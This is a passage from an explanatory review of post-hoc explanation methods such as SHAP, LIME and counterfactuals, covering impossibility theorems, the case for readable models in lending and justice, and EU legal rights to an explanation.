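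Specificity is the rule's chance of recognising the first behaviour, and sensitivity is its chance of recognising the second. Both are worst-case figures, taken for whichever model with that behaviour the rule handles worst. The theorem is

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

A user who ignores the attributions and tosses a coin reaches this limit, recognising 50% of rising scores and 50% of falling ones. A rule guaranteed to recognise at least 90% of falling scores can't be guaranteed to recognise more than 10% of rising ones.

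The proof assumes that the feature varies continuously around the applicant's value and that some reference cases lie outside the range the user is asking about. It also assumes that the class of possible models includes any model that shows one of the two behaviours inside that range and follows straight lines outside it. Reasonably large neural networks made of units that turn negative numbers into zero meet this second condition. Linear models don't meet it, and attributions do reveal how they behave.

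### Bending the model far from the applicant

The proof keeps the model's scores the same near the applicant and changes them further away to give the attribution any value the researchers choose. Suppose a model uses only income. The applicant earns £30,000, the user asks about incomes from £25,000 to £35,000, and the reference is one customer who earns £45,000. The attribution for income is then the score at £30,000 minus the score at £45,000. The table shows five models whose scores follow straight lines between the incomes given.

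| Model | £25,000 | £30,000 | £35,000 | £45,000 | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0 |
| B | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0 |
| C | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| D | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| E | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.20 |

Income gets an attribution of zero under models A, B and C, even though a small pay rise would help the applicant under A, hurt them under B and make no difference under C. Models A and D give the same output as each other at every income in the tested range, but their attributions for income differ. For several features, the researchers build one such function per feature and add the functions together.

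Asking about a narrower range doesn't help, because the attribution still depends on the score at £45,000. Han and colleagues proved in their "no free lunch" theorem that an explanation must work badly in some neighbourhood. Here the explanation can fail in the neighbourhood the user asked about.

### What a gradient can settle

The gradient at £30,000 is positive for model A and negative for model B, so it distinguishes the two models. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that gradients can show whether an output is sensitive to a sufficiently small change in a feature, a task on which complete and linear methods can do no better than guessing.

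However, the change must be smaller for some models than for others, and in the proof it is chosen separately for each model. If the user fixes the change in advance at £10, a model could be flat at exactly £30,000 but rise steeply a few pounds above it. Its gradient at £30,000 would be zero, like that of a model that ignores income. To rule this out, the user would need to know a limit on how fast the gradient can change.

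Bilodeau and colleagues also show that the sign of an attribution can mislead even for very simple models. They consider models with output axⁿ − x, where a is drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. For n = 2, an input of 1 and reference values with mean 0 and mean square 0.75, the attribution is 0.25a − 1, while the slope at that input is 2a − 1. When a is between 0.5 and 4, as it is for 31% of the models, the attribution is negative although the output rises with x at that input.

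The attribution is almost never positive here, so a user who relies on its sign does no better than one who always answers "falls". But anyone who knows the model's form and the reference values can calculate *a* from the attribution and so recover the whole model.

### Tests on eight datasets

The theorem leaves open whether attributions work for models produced by ordinary training. To test this, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten neural networks on each of eight datasets. Five datasets were tables, on subjects such as credit approval and the age of shellfish, and three were standard collections of small images.

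For 20 examples from each dataset, they varied one feature at a time, using 20 values within 10% of the feature's range on either side of its original value. They recorded whether the output was higher on average when the feature increased than when it decreased, and whether the output varied unusually widely. Then they checked how well each method's attributions predicted these two results.

SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed about as well as guessing in almost all of the experiments. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but they often failed to beat guessing too. On images, every method performed about as well as guessing.

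The failure on the first question may come partly from the researchers treating a larger attribution as stronger evidence that increasing the feature raises the output. That rule fails even for a linear model in which income raises the score, because SHAP gives income a negative value for anyone who earns less than average. This might also explain why Integrated Gradients generally did better when the reference was each feature's minimum instead of its average. Nobody is below the minimum, so in a linear model the attribution's sign then matches the direction of the effect.

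The theorem doesn't depend on this choice, since it covers every possible rule for reading the attributions. The image results are narrower than they might seem, because each feature was a single pixel, while people who read heat maps usually look at whole regions.

### Querying the model instead

For users who can query the model, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend testing the question directly. Suppose the output can't change by more than L for each unit of change in a feature. The user tries n random values within a distance δ and raises an alarm if any of them changes the output by more than a threshold ε. This test never gives a false alarm about a feature that has no effect, and its sensitivity is

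1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

The calculation resembles the one for an auditor who makes 300 random changes, but here the user knows how likely each query is to find a large effect, because the limit on the slope means that such an effect can't be confined to a tiny interval.

For L = 1, a 5% change in the feature and a 1% change in the output, five queries give a sensitivity of 92%. The number of queries grows exponentially with the number of features that change together. For ten pixels of a watermark, the researchers calculate that exceeding 90% sensitivity takes roughly 20,000 queries. Knowing the slope limit does not exempt SHAP or Integrated Gradients from the impossibility result, because the proof also holds for models that obey such a limit.

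A user who doesn't know L can still run the test but can't calculate its sensitivity.

### Whether an explanation narrows down the model

Bilodeau and colleagues start with a particular question about the model, whereas Günther and colleagues ask whether an explanation reveals anything substantial about the model, whatever the user wants to know.

The impossibility proofs start from the set of models that the observer considers possible, such as all decision trees with at most three levels. After seeing the output for one input, the observer keeps only the models that give that output, and after seeing the explanation, only those that also fit it. The explanation is "non-trivial" if it rules out at least one of the models that gave the right output, and "informative" if it makes the remaining set less complex.

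An explanation can rule out a few models without showing how the model behaves at other inputs. For example, a decision tree's output is constant except where it jumps, so its gradient is almost always zero. Observing a zero gradient at one input excludes only the trees that jump exactly there, and the remaining trees can still have almost any output elsewhere.

Günther and colleagues measure complexity with Rademacher complexity, which is a set's ability to fit random labels. It is calculated for a set of models F as

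R(F) = average of [ the largest value of (1/n) × Σ σᵢ f(xᵢ) for any f in F ]

The xᵢ are n random inputs, and each label σᵢ is +1 or −1 with equal probability. A set that contains a model for every pattern of labels scores high. A set with only one model scores zero on average, because that model's outputs don't depend on the labels.

Suppose an observer knows only that the lender approves (+1) or declines (−1) each of the eight kinds of applicant, and that all eight are equally common. The table shows the complexity for n = 1.

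| What the observer has learned | Possible models | Complexity |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 256 | 1 |
| One applicant's decision | 128 | 0.875 |
| The decision and one counterfactual | 64 | 0.75 |
| The lender's full rule | 1 | 0 |

The counterfactual is informative because it settles the decision for one more of the eight kinds of applicant, and a random applicant has a one in eight chance of being that kind. If income can take any value, a random applicant almost never has exactly the income named in the counterfactual, so the counterfactual leaves the complexity unchanged when the model could make any decision at other incomes.

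An explanation can be faithful without being informative. If a bank explains a score of 0.5 by repeating that the score was 0.5, the statement is true and depends on the model, but it rules out nothing that the output hadn't already ruled out.

### What different explanations reveal

Whether an explanation is informative depends heavily on what the observer already knows about the model. The table gives the main results for continuous inputs.

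| Explanation | Not informative if the observer knows only that the model is | Informative if the observer also knows |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | A differentiable function | Limits on the slope and on how fast it changes |
| SHAP values | A decision tree of any depth | A limit on the tree's depth |
| Anchor that holds less than 100% of the time | A decision tree of any depth | A limit on the tree's depth |
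| Counterfactual that may not be the nearest | A tree of any depth, or any continuous function | A limit on the tree's depth, or a limit on the slope together with the counterfactual's score |

A gradient describes a model's behavior only very close to a given input. The proof changes a model in a tiny area around the applicant so that the gradient there has the required value, and leaves the rest of the model unchanged. Limiting the slope doesn't prevent this, because the slope can still change abruptly. Even if a model is linear apart from tiny ripples, the gradient may describe a ripple instead of the overall trend.

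Although SHAP uses inputs far from the applicant, its values depend only on the model's average output and on inputs that share at least one exact feature value with the applicant. When every feature varies continuously, almost no random customer shares one. A deep enough tree can therefore assign any outputs to a sample of other customers while keeping the applicant's SHAP values the same.

The result also holds when the model is a sum of single-feature trees of any depth, although SHAP then gives each feature's exact contribution relative to its average. Kernel SHAP gets near-perfect scores for additive models in Carmichael and Scheirer's benchmark, but an explanation can correctly divide the credit for one output and still give no information about the output for a slightly different income.

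An anchor that holds 95% of the time allows exceptions but doesn't show where they are. A deep tree can place any sample of customers among the exceptions, however large the sample. An anchor that always holds is informative for trees of any depth, provided it covers a measurable share of the inputs. The nearest counterfactual is also informative, because every closer input gets the original decision, but most search methods aren't guaranteed to find it.

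### Attesting a whole neighbourhood

Explanations that are guaranteed to hold throughout a region are therefore informative even when the observer knows little about the model. Günther and colleagues suggest adding such a guarantee to explanations that lack one. For a gradient, the provider could state a radius around the applicant and a limit on how much the gradient varies within it. The gradient then becomes informative if the observer also knows a limit on the model's slope. By the same reasoning, a formal proof that no change of up to 5% per pixel can flip a label is informative in a way that an ordinary counterfactual is not.

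A follow-up paper, *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026), turns these guarantees into plain instructions. In a hypothetical case, a bank refuses a loan to a 32-year-old and advises raising an account balance from $4,000 to $14,000. The applicant saves $5,000 a year and reapplies at 34. The original counterfactual kept the age at 32, so it does not guarantee the outcome of the new application.

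An explanation card would state which other changes are safe. The researchers made one for a decision tree trained on German credit data. Its advice to an applicant without savings is to save 100 Deutschmarks. According to the card, saving more would also work as long as the applicant doesn't open a checking account. Housing makes no difference, but a new job might change the decision.

A provider can read the conditions in such a card from the branches of a small decision tree. For a large neural network, the provider might have to prove them by formal verification, which is slow. The applicant would also have to trust the provider, or an auditor would have to check the card. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg found that such checks become impractical when the attested regions are small, unless the auditor can choose inputs.

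### Worst cases and trained models

One objection is that no bank would use a model like A, under which a pay rise first helps and then hurts. Günther and colleagues reply that an applicant can't assume this. They give the example of a random forest whose decision boundary is so uneven that exceeding the change named in a counterfactual can undo its effect.

The proofs limit what an observer can justifiably conclude from an explanation. They don't imply that a typical model behaves strangely. Even if a model is perfectly regular, an observer who doesn't know this can't base any conclusions on its regularity.

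In practice, people usually assume some regularity in a model's behavior, and they are often right. LIME raised students' accuracy by 11.3 percentage points on Hase and Bansal's tabular data, which would have been very unlikely if its weights had contained no information about other cases. The students could apply the weights to new people because the model treated similar people similarly. The theorems don't contradict this result, but they show that the students' success depended on an assumption the students couldn't confirm from the weights.

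The definition of "informative" is also a weak test, because any reduction in complexity counts. A gradient is informative whenever there is a limit on how fast the model's slope can change, even if that limit is enormous. If the slope can't change at all, the model is linear, and one gradient and one output determine it completely. For trees of up to 30 levels, the proof that SHAP is informative uses samples of more than a billion inputs. Günther and colleagues acknowledge that they still need a way to measure how much information an explanation provides. Until they have one, the positive results can't show that an explanation of a particular model is useful.

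*The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) gives a separate proof about rankings of features by overall importance, for models that differ only in their training. Suppose income and the ratio of debt to income are so closely related that random choices made during training determine which one matters more to the model. A ranking that is faithful to each model must then change when the bank retrains, so a ranking that stays the same must be wrong about some of the models unless it declares the two features tied.

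Feature rankings were unstable in 68% of 77 public datasets. Averaging SHAP values over at least 25 retrained models brought the rate of reversals below 1%, but it leaves features tied when the data support them equally. The average reasonably summarizes what the data support. It is less useful to an applicant refused by one particular model, which may have relied on income alone.

Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem shows that a user can safely infer little from an explanation method that satisfies completeness and linearity. Caraker and colleagues wrongly describe it as a proof that the two properties can't coexist, since SHAP has both.

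### One explanation or many

Günther and colleagues analyse a single explanation, but an auditor may collect thousands. They state that if each explanation is uninformative, any number of them will be uninformative together. This is plausible for gradients of arbitrary differentiable functions, because the proof relies on altering a model around the explained input, and one can do the same around every explained input. The general claim would need its own proof. Two halves of a code can together reveal a message even if neither reveals anything alone, and one could construct an artificial class of models whose explanations are likewise informative only in combination.

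For more restricted classes of model, enough explanations can reveal almost everything about a model. *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations* (2018) proves that one gradient is enough to learn a linear model. For a two-layer network with h hidden units whose weights meet a certain condition, a number of gradients and outputs proportional to h log h is enough to build, with high probability, a copy that behaves identically. In experiments on images of digits and small colour photographs, gradients cut the number of queries needed to learn a model by orders of magnitude.

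Counterfactuals can also let someone copy a model. *Model Reconstruction Using Counterfactual Explanations* (2024) derives guarantees that relate the number of counterfactuals to the accuracy of the copy, for neural networks and other models with limited slopes. Its method needs counterfactuals reasonably close to the decision boundary, but not necessarily the nearest ones.

The mathematical guarantees for both kinds of explanation fit Günther and colleagues' theory, because they assume a restricted class of models in advance. The image experiments with gradients worked even when the person copying the model didn't know its class. Someone who collects enough explanations of an ordinary trained network can therefore learn a great deal about it, but a refused applicant usually receives only one. Companies have a reason to limit how many they release, since a competitor could use them to copy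 the model.

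## Whether to rely on post-hoc explanations in high-stakes decisions

A bank that wants to automate its lending can train a black box and explain each refusal afterwards, or it can use a model that people can read. Rudin argues that banks, courts and hospitals should use readable models for high-stakes decisions. The argument runs as follows:

1. An explanation that always agreed with the black box would make the black box unnecessary, because people could use the explanation instead.
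2. Any simpler explanation must therefore be wrong about some inputs, and users can't tell which.
3. Readable models are often just as accurate, so high-stakes decisions should use them.

### Leaving things out without being wrong

An explanation can replace a model. In the lender example, the rule "approve anyone with a steady income and either low debt or a listed postcode" matches all eight decisions, so the lender could discard its formula and publish the rule, losing only the scores.

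But an explanation can be simpler than the model without being wrong. Surrogate models such as LIME's formula give an answer for every input, so they are wrong wherever they differ from the model. The statement "anyone with a steady income and low debt gets the loan" is simpler than the lender's formula and always true, because it covers only those applicants.

Rudin separately objects that incomplete explanations can leave out too much to make sense. In one example, the heat map explaining why a picture might show a Siberian husky looked almost the same as the one explaining why it might show a transverse flute.

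Moshkovitz and colleagues note that explanations often give up some fidelity to be easier to use, and that whether this is acceptable depends only on the task. A loan applicant considering paying off a debt may only need to know that this would be enough to get the loan. An auditor looking for discrimination also needs to know whether the model used the applicant's postcode. Even a correct explanation can be useless. For example, a heat map may mark a breast lesion that the radiologist has already found but not help diagnose it.

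### What a readable model costs

Rudin's main example is COMPAS, a proprietary tool that American courts use to estimate whether someone will be arrested again. It uses more than 130 pieces of information. A program called CORELS produced a much shorter model, which predicts an arrest within two years for

- men aged 18 to 20,
- people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and
- anyone with more than three prior offences.

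The two models had similar rates of correct and false alarms on data from Broward County, Florida. The shorter model's form is also easier to fill in correctly. If clerks mistype 1% of answers at random, about 73% of forms with 130 answers will contain a mistake, compared with 3% of forms with three answers.

This comparison is weaker evidence about complex models than it seems. Experts designed COMPAS by hand, and Rudin says its documentation suggests that people could read it if the company published it. The example therefore shows that a secret model is not necessarily more accurate than a public one. However, Rudin separately reports that readable machine-learning methods predict rearrest about as well as standard ones.

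Readability can even improve accuracy. When Rudin helped predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. The team gained much more by interpreting the results, which exposed errors in the data and false assumptions about where the data came from.

Finding a good readable model takes work. CORELS searches for the list of rules that minimises

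(share of training cases misclassified) + λ × (number of rules)

With λ = 0.01, the program adds a rule only if it reduces the error rate by at least one percentage point. Such searches can be extremely slow in the worst case, although CORELS took less than a minute on the Florida data. People who know the subject also have to decide what "readable" should mean in that subject. Many organisations have nobody trained to build such a model.

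Rudin limits the claim about accuracy mainly to structured data with meaningful features, such as the answers on a loan form. For images, Rudin claims only that designers can build in some kinds of readability without losing accuracy. The document-reading model CoExVQA, which had to show its evidence, was clearly less accurate than a standard model.

Large language models have no readable equivalent, which is a reason to study them with post-hoc methods. But this doesn't justify using a language model for loan decisions if a short list of rules would predict repayment just as well.

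Rudin suggests a law that would ban black boxes from certain high-stakes decisions whenever a readable model performs equally well. A weaker proposal would require organisations that introduce a black box to report how accurate readable models are on the same task. The weaker version is easier to apply to images and text, because it would show how much accuracy is lost by using a readable model, without assuming that none is lost.

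A readable model always has a faithful explanation, but people may not understand it. In the apartment experiment, people who saw all eight of a linear model's weights were the worst at guessing its predictions.

### When the two sides want different things

A partial explanation may be good enough for its purpose, but someone has to choose what it leaves out. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) argues that this choice makes post-hoc explanations unsuitable when the people giving and receiving them have opposing interests. An engineer debugging a model wants the most revealing explanation available, but a bank that has refused a loan has a reason to prefer one that the applicant can't contest.

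The bank can influence the explanation through at least four choices:

- **The method.** Four methods explained the same model's prediction about one person's income. SHAP gave a large weight to the first of 12 features, while a method based on counterfactuals gave the most weight to the ninth.
- **The settings.** On a German credit dataset with 20 features, a single counterfactual method could produce more than 100 different explanations for each person.
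- **The model.** Two models trained on diabetes data agreed on 94% of their predictions, but SHAP could explain a prediction they shared in different ways. On the credit data, fewer than half of the counterfactuals that worked for one model and a typical applicant also worked for another model.
- **The reference data.** By comparing an applicant from a listed postcode with a reference who also lives in one, the lender can bring the postcode's SHAP value down to zero.

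These choices let the lender run a respected method correctly and still pick the result that suits it. Unlike the suppliers who fool LIME and SHAP, it doesn't need to rig its model. Bordt and colleagues add that the applicant can't demand the "correct" attribution instead, because there is no single correct way to divide credit among a complicated model's features.

They recommend that an outside examiner ignore the explanations and test the decisions directly. Even checking that an explanation matches the model requires querying the model, and an examiner who can query it can look for discrimination without the explanation. Access to the code and training data would also reveal tampering, but not which of two legitimate explanations is better.

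The argument is strongest against feature attributions. Each of the 100 counterfactuals for a credit applicant can be true of the model, so the bank's choice among them affects what the applicant learns but not whether it is true. It also goes too far to call explanations useless to an examiner who can query the model, since a true counterfactual can show the examiner where to look, but a bank with something to hide is unlikely to provide the most useful one.

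Readable models may not remove the conflict of interest either. Bordt and colleagues expect these models to be harder to manipulate but know of no research that tests this in adversarial settings. They also consider medical diagnosis cooperative only "to a degree". A company that builds a diagnostic tool with doctors shares the doctors' interest in a useful explanation, but it also wants to sell the tool.

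### What European law requires

Some people already have a legal right to an explanation, whichever kind of model made the decision. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that software makes alone and that have legal or similarly serious effects on a person. Article 15(1)(h) also entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved", a phrase the Court of Justice interpreted in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22, 2025).

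An Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment. According to *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release about its ruling in the case, the company responsible must describe the procedure and principles "actually applied". The customer must be able to understand which personal data the company used and how, and to challenge the decision.

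The Court suggested that it could be appropriate to tell the customer how far different data would have changed the result. Handing over an algorithm is not enough, because an algorithm isn't a concise and intelligible explanation. If the company considers the information a trade secret, it must give the information to a supervisory authority or court, which decides how much the customer may see. A national law can't set a general rule excluding access to trade secrets.

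The EU's AI Act contains a separate right. Under the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, people can ask for "clear and meaningful explanations of the role of the AI system" in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The right covers decisions that

- an organisation takes on the basis of output from a high-risk system listed in the Act's Annex III, with one category excepted,
- have legal or similarly significant effects on the person, and
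- in that person's view, harm their health, safety or fundamental rights.

The right applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide it, so its practical effect will probably be limited, according to an opinion article published by AlgoSoc. It could matter most when a loan officer makes the final decision with the help of a score, because the GDPR's restrictions apply to decisions made by software alone.

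As of December 2026, it is unclear whether anyone can use the right in Article 86. The right formally took effect on 2 August 2026, the AI Act's general starting date, because Article 86 has no later date of its own. But *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the rules that classify Annex III systems as high-risk until 2 December 2027, and those rules define which systems the right covers.

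The same regulation also makes an exception for high-risk systems already in use before the postponed rules start. The Act will apply to their operators only if the systems' design later changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. Read literally, this could leave a bank's existing credit-scoring system outside Article 86 even after December 2027. BEUC's *EU adopts the AI Omnibus* (2026) criticises the delay to the high-risk rules, which cover hiring, credit scoring and insurance. For now, a refused applicant has a clearer route to an explanation under the GDPR.

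### What each task can offer a refused applicant

Rudin complained that European law left open whether an explanation had to be accurate, complete or faithful to the model. The 2025 ruling partly settles this for the GDPR because it requires a description of the procedure actually applied, which has to be faithful. The ruling doesn't specify a method for producing that description.

Suppose the lender refuses the applicant with a steady income, an unlisted postcode and high debt. An explanation that supports **simulation** would let this applicant work out the decision from the answers on the form. The lender's true rule does this and also shows how the lender used each answer. SHAP's values of 0.20 for income, −0.05 for postcode and −0.15 for debt show only how the method divides credit among the three answers. The impossibility proofs show that, for a flexible model, such values may not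 even reveal which way the output would move if an answer changed.

**Verification** can help the applicant challenge a mistake. If the letter gives high debt as a reason but the applicant has paid off the debt, the lender has probably used the wrong data. But a decision can be consistent with a false explanation, so this check can't show that the lender followed the procedure it describes. Someone with access to the model would have to test that. Under the ruling, disputed trade secrets go to an authority or court, which decides what the applicant may see, but this is not the same as ordering an audit of the model.

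The **counterfactual task** is closest to the Court's suggestion. The lender can truthfully write, "With low debt, you would have got the loan." But if the letter includes only that, the applicant won't learn that the postcode mattered, so the lender probably hasn't explained which data it used and how. A better letter would give the effect of each answer separately: low debt or a listed postcode would have led to approval, while losing the steady income would have made no difference. If the form had more questions, this list could miss effects that appear only when several answers change together.

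A lender with a readable model would still have to explain it in plain words, because the Court doesn't accept an algorithm by itself as an explanation, but it could do so without approximating the model. A lender with a black box can list the data it used and test individual changes to the data, but will find it much harder to say how the model combines them.

Article 86 also covers the AI system's role in the decision, which no explanation of the model can provide. If a loan officer sees a score of 0.5 and refuses the loan, the applicant may need to know whether the officer could have overruled the system and whether officers ever do. According to a recital to the AI Act on Springlex, an unofficial copy of the text, the explanation should give people a basis for exercising their rights. BEUC's *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) likewise argues that the explanation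 must let consumers challenge decisions effectively.

### Whether anyone checks the explanations

Few users of explanation methods seem to have legal duties in mind. In Moshkovitz and colleagues' survey of 34 researchers and practitioners, only 8.8% said that complying with regulations was a goal of their recent project. Most wanted to understand patterns in data, increase trust or debug a model.

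| Answer | Share of the 34 |
|---|---|
| Chose a method because it was easy to implement or well documented | 52.9% |
| Chose a method because it was popular | 47.1% |
| Chose a method because it had rigorous research behind it | 29.4% |
| Did not know how to check an explanation's quality | 44.1% |
| Did not evaluate faithfulness, or assumed it | 23.5% |
| Ran a user study | 11.8% |
| Found explanations at least moderately helpful | 76.5% |

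The high rating for helpfulness may be partly justified. An engineer can follow up a hint from an unreliable heat map, find a real fault in the data and confirm it by other means. An applicant who can't test the model has no such safeguard. However, the sample may be biased, and Moshkovitz and colleagues warn that earlier research found some practitioners were enthusiastic about explanations they misunderstood.

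Published research gives practitioners little help with checking explanations. Few of the papers that Moshkovitz and colleagues reviewed formally defined what an explanation should achieve. Of the reviewed papers, 56% claimed to evaluate faithfulness and only 11% included a user study. The review left out human-computer interaction conferences, where user studies are more common.

Moshkovitz and colleagues want researchers to define an explanation's purpose and intended users first, make claims that an experiment could refute, and then test whether the explanation helps those users. An automated score should count as evidence of usefulness only if researchers have shown that it predicts how well people do on a particular task. They don't propose pausing the development of new methods, and they don't criticize research that studies a model's internals to advance science.

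They also consider three opposing views. One is that the field is too young for foundations, since many existing methods are broken and it may be better to discard them and explore. They reply that foundations need not be theorems about existing methods, and that clear goals and tests would also apply to future ones. This answers much of the objection, because researchers need tests to know which methods to discard.

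Another view is that quick, informal methods help practitioners now, while theory may take years. Moshkovitz and colleagues expect theoretical foundations to bring larger gains in the long run, but most respondents to their survey found today's tools helpful, which gives some support to the argument for informal methods. That argument is most convincing for debugging, where a wrong explanation may waste an engineer's afternoon, and least convincing for decisions about loans or bail.

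Finally, agreement might emerge from trial and error, as it did in deep learning, where working methods came before theory. Moshkovitz and colleagues reply that deep learning had a clear measure of progress, how well its models predicted, and that explainability has no equivalent. The simulatability gain could be such a measure for explanations meant to help people predict a model, but researchers would have to test it on people much more often than they do now.
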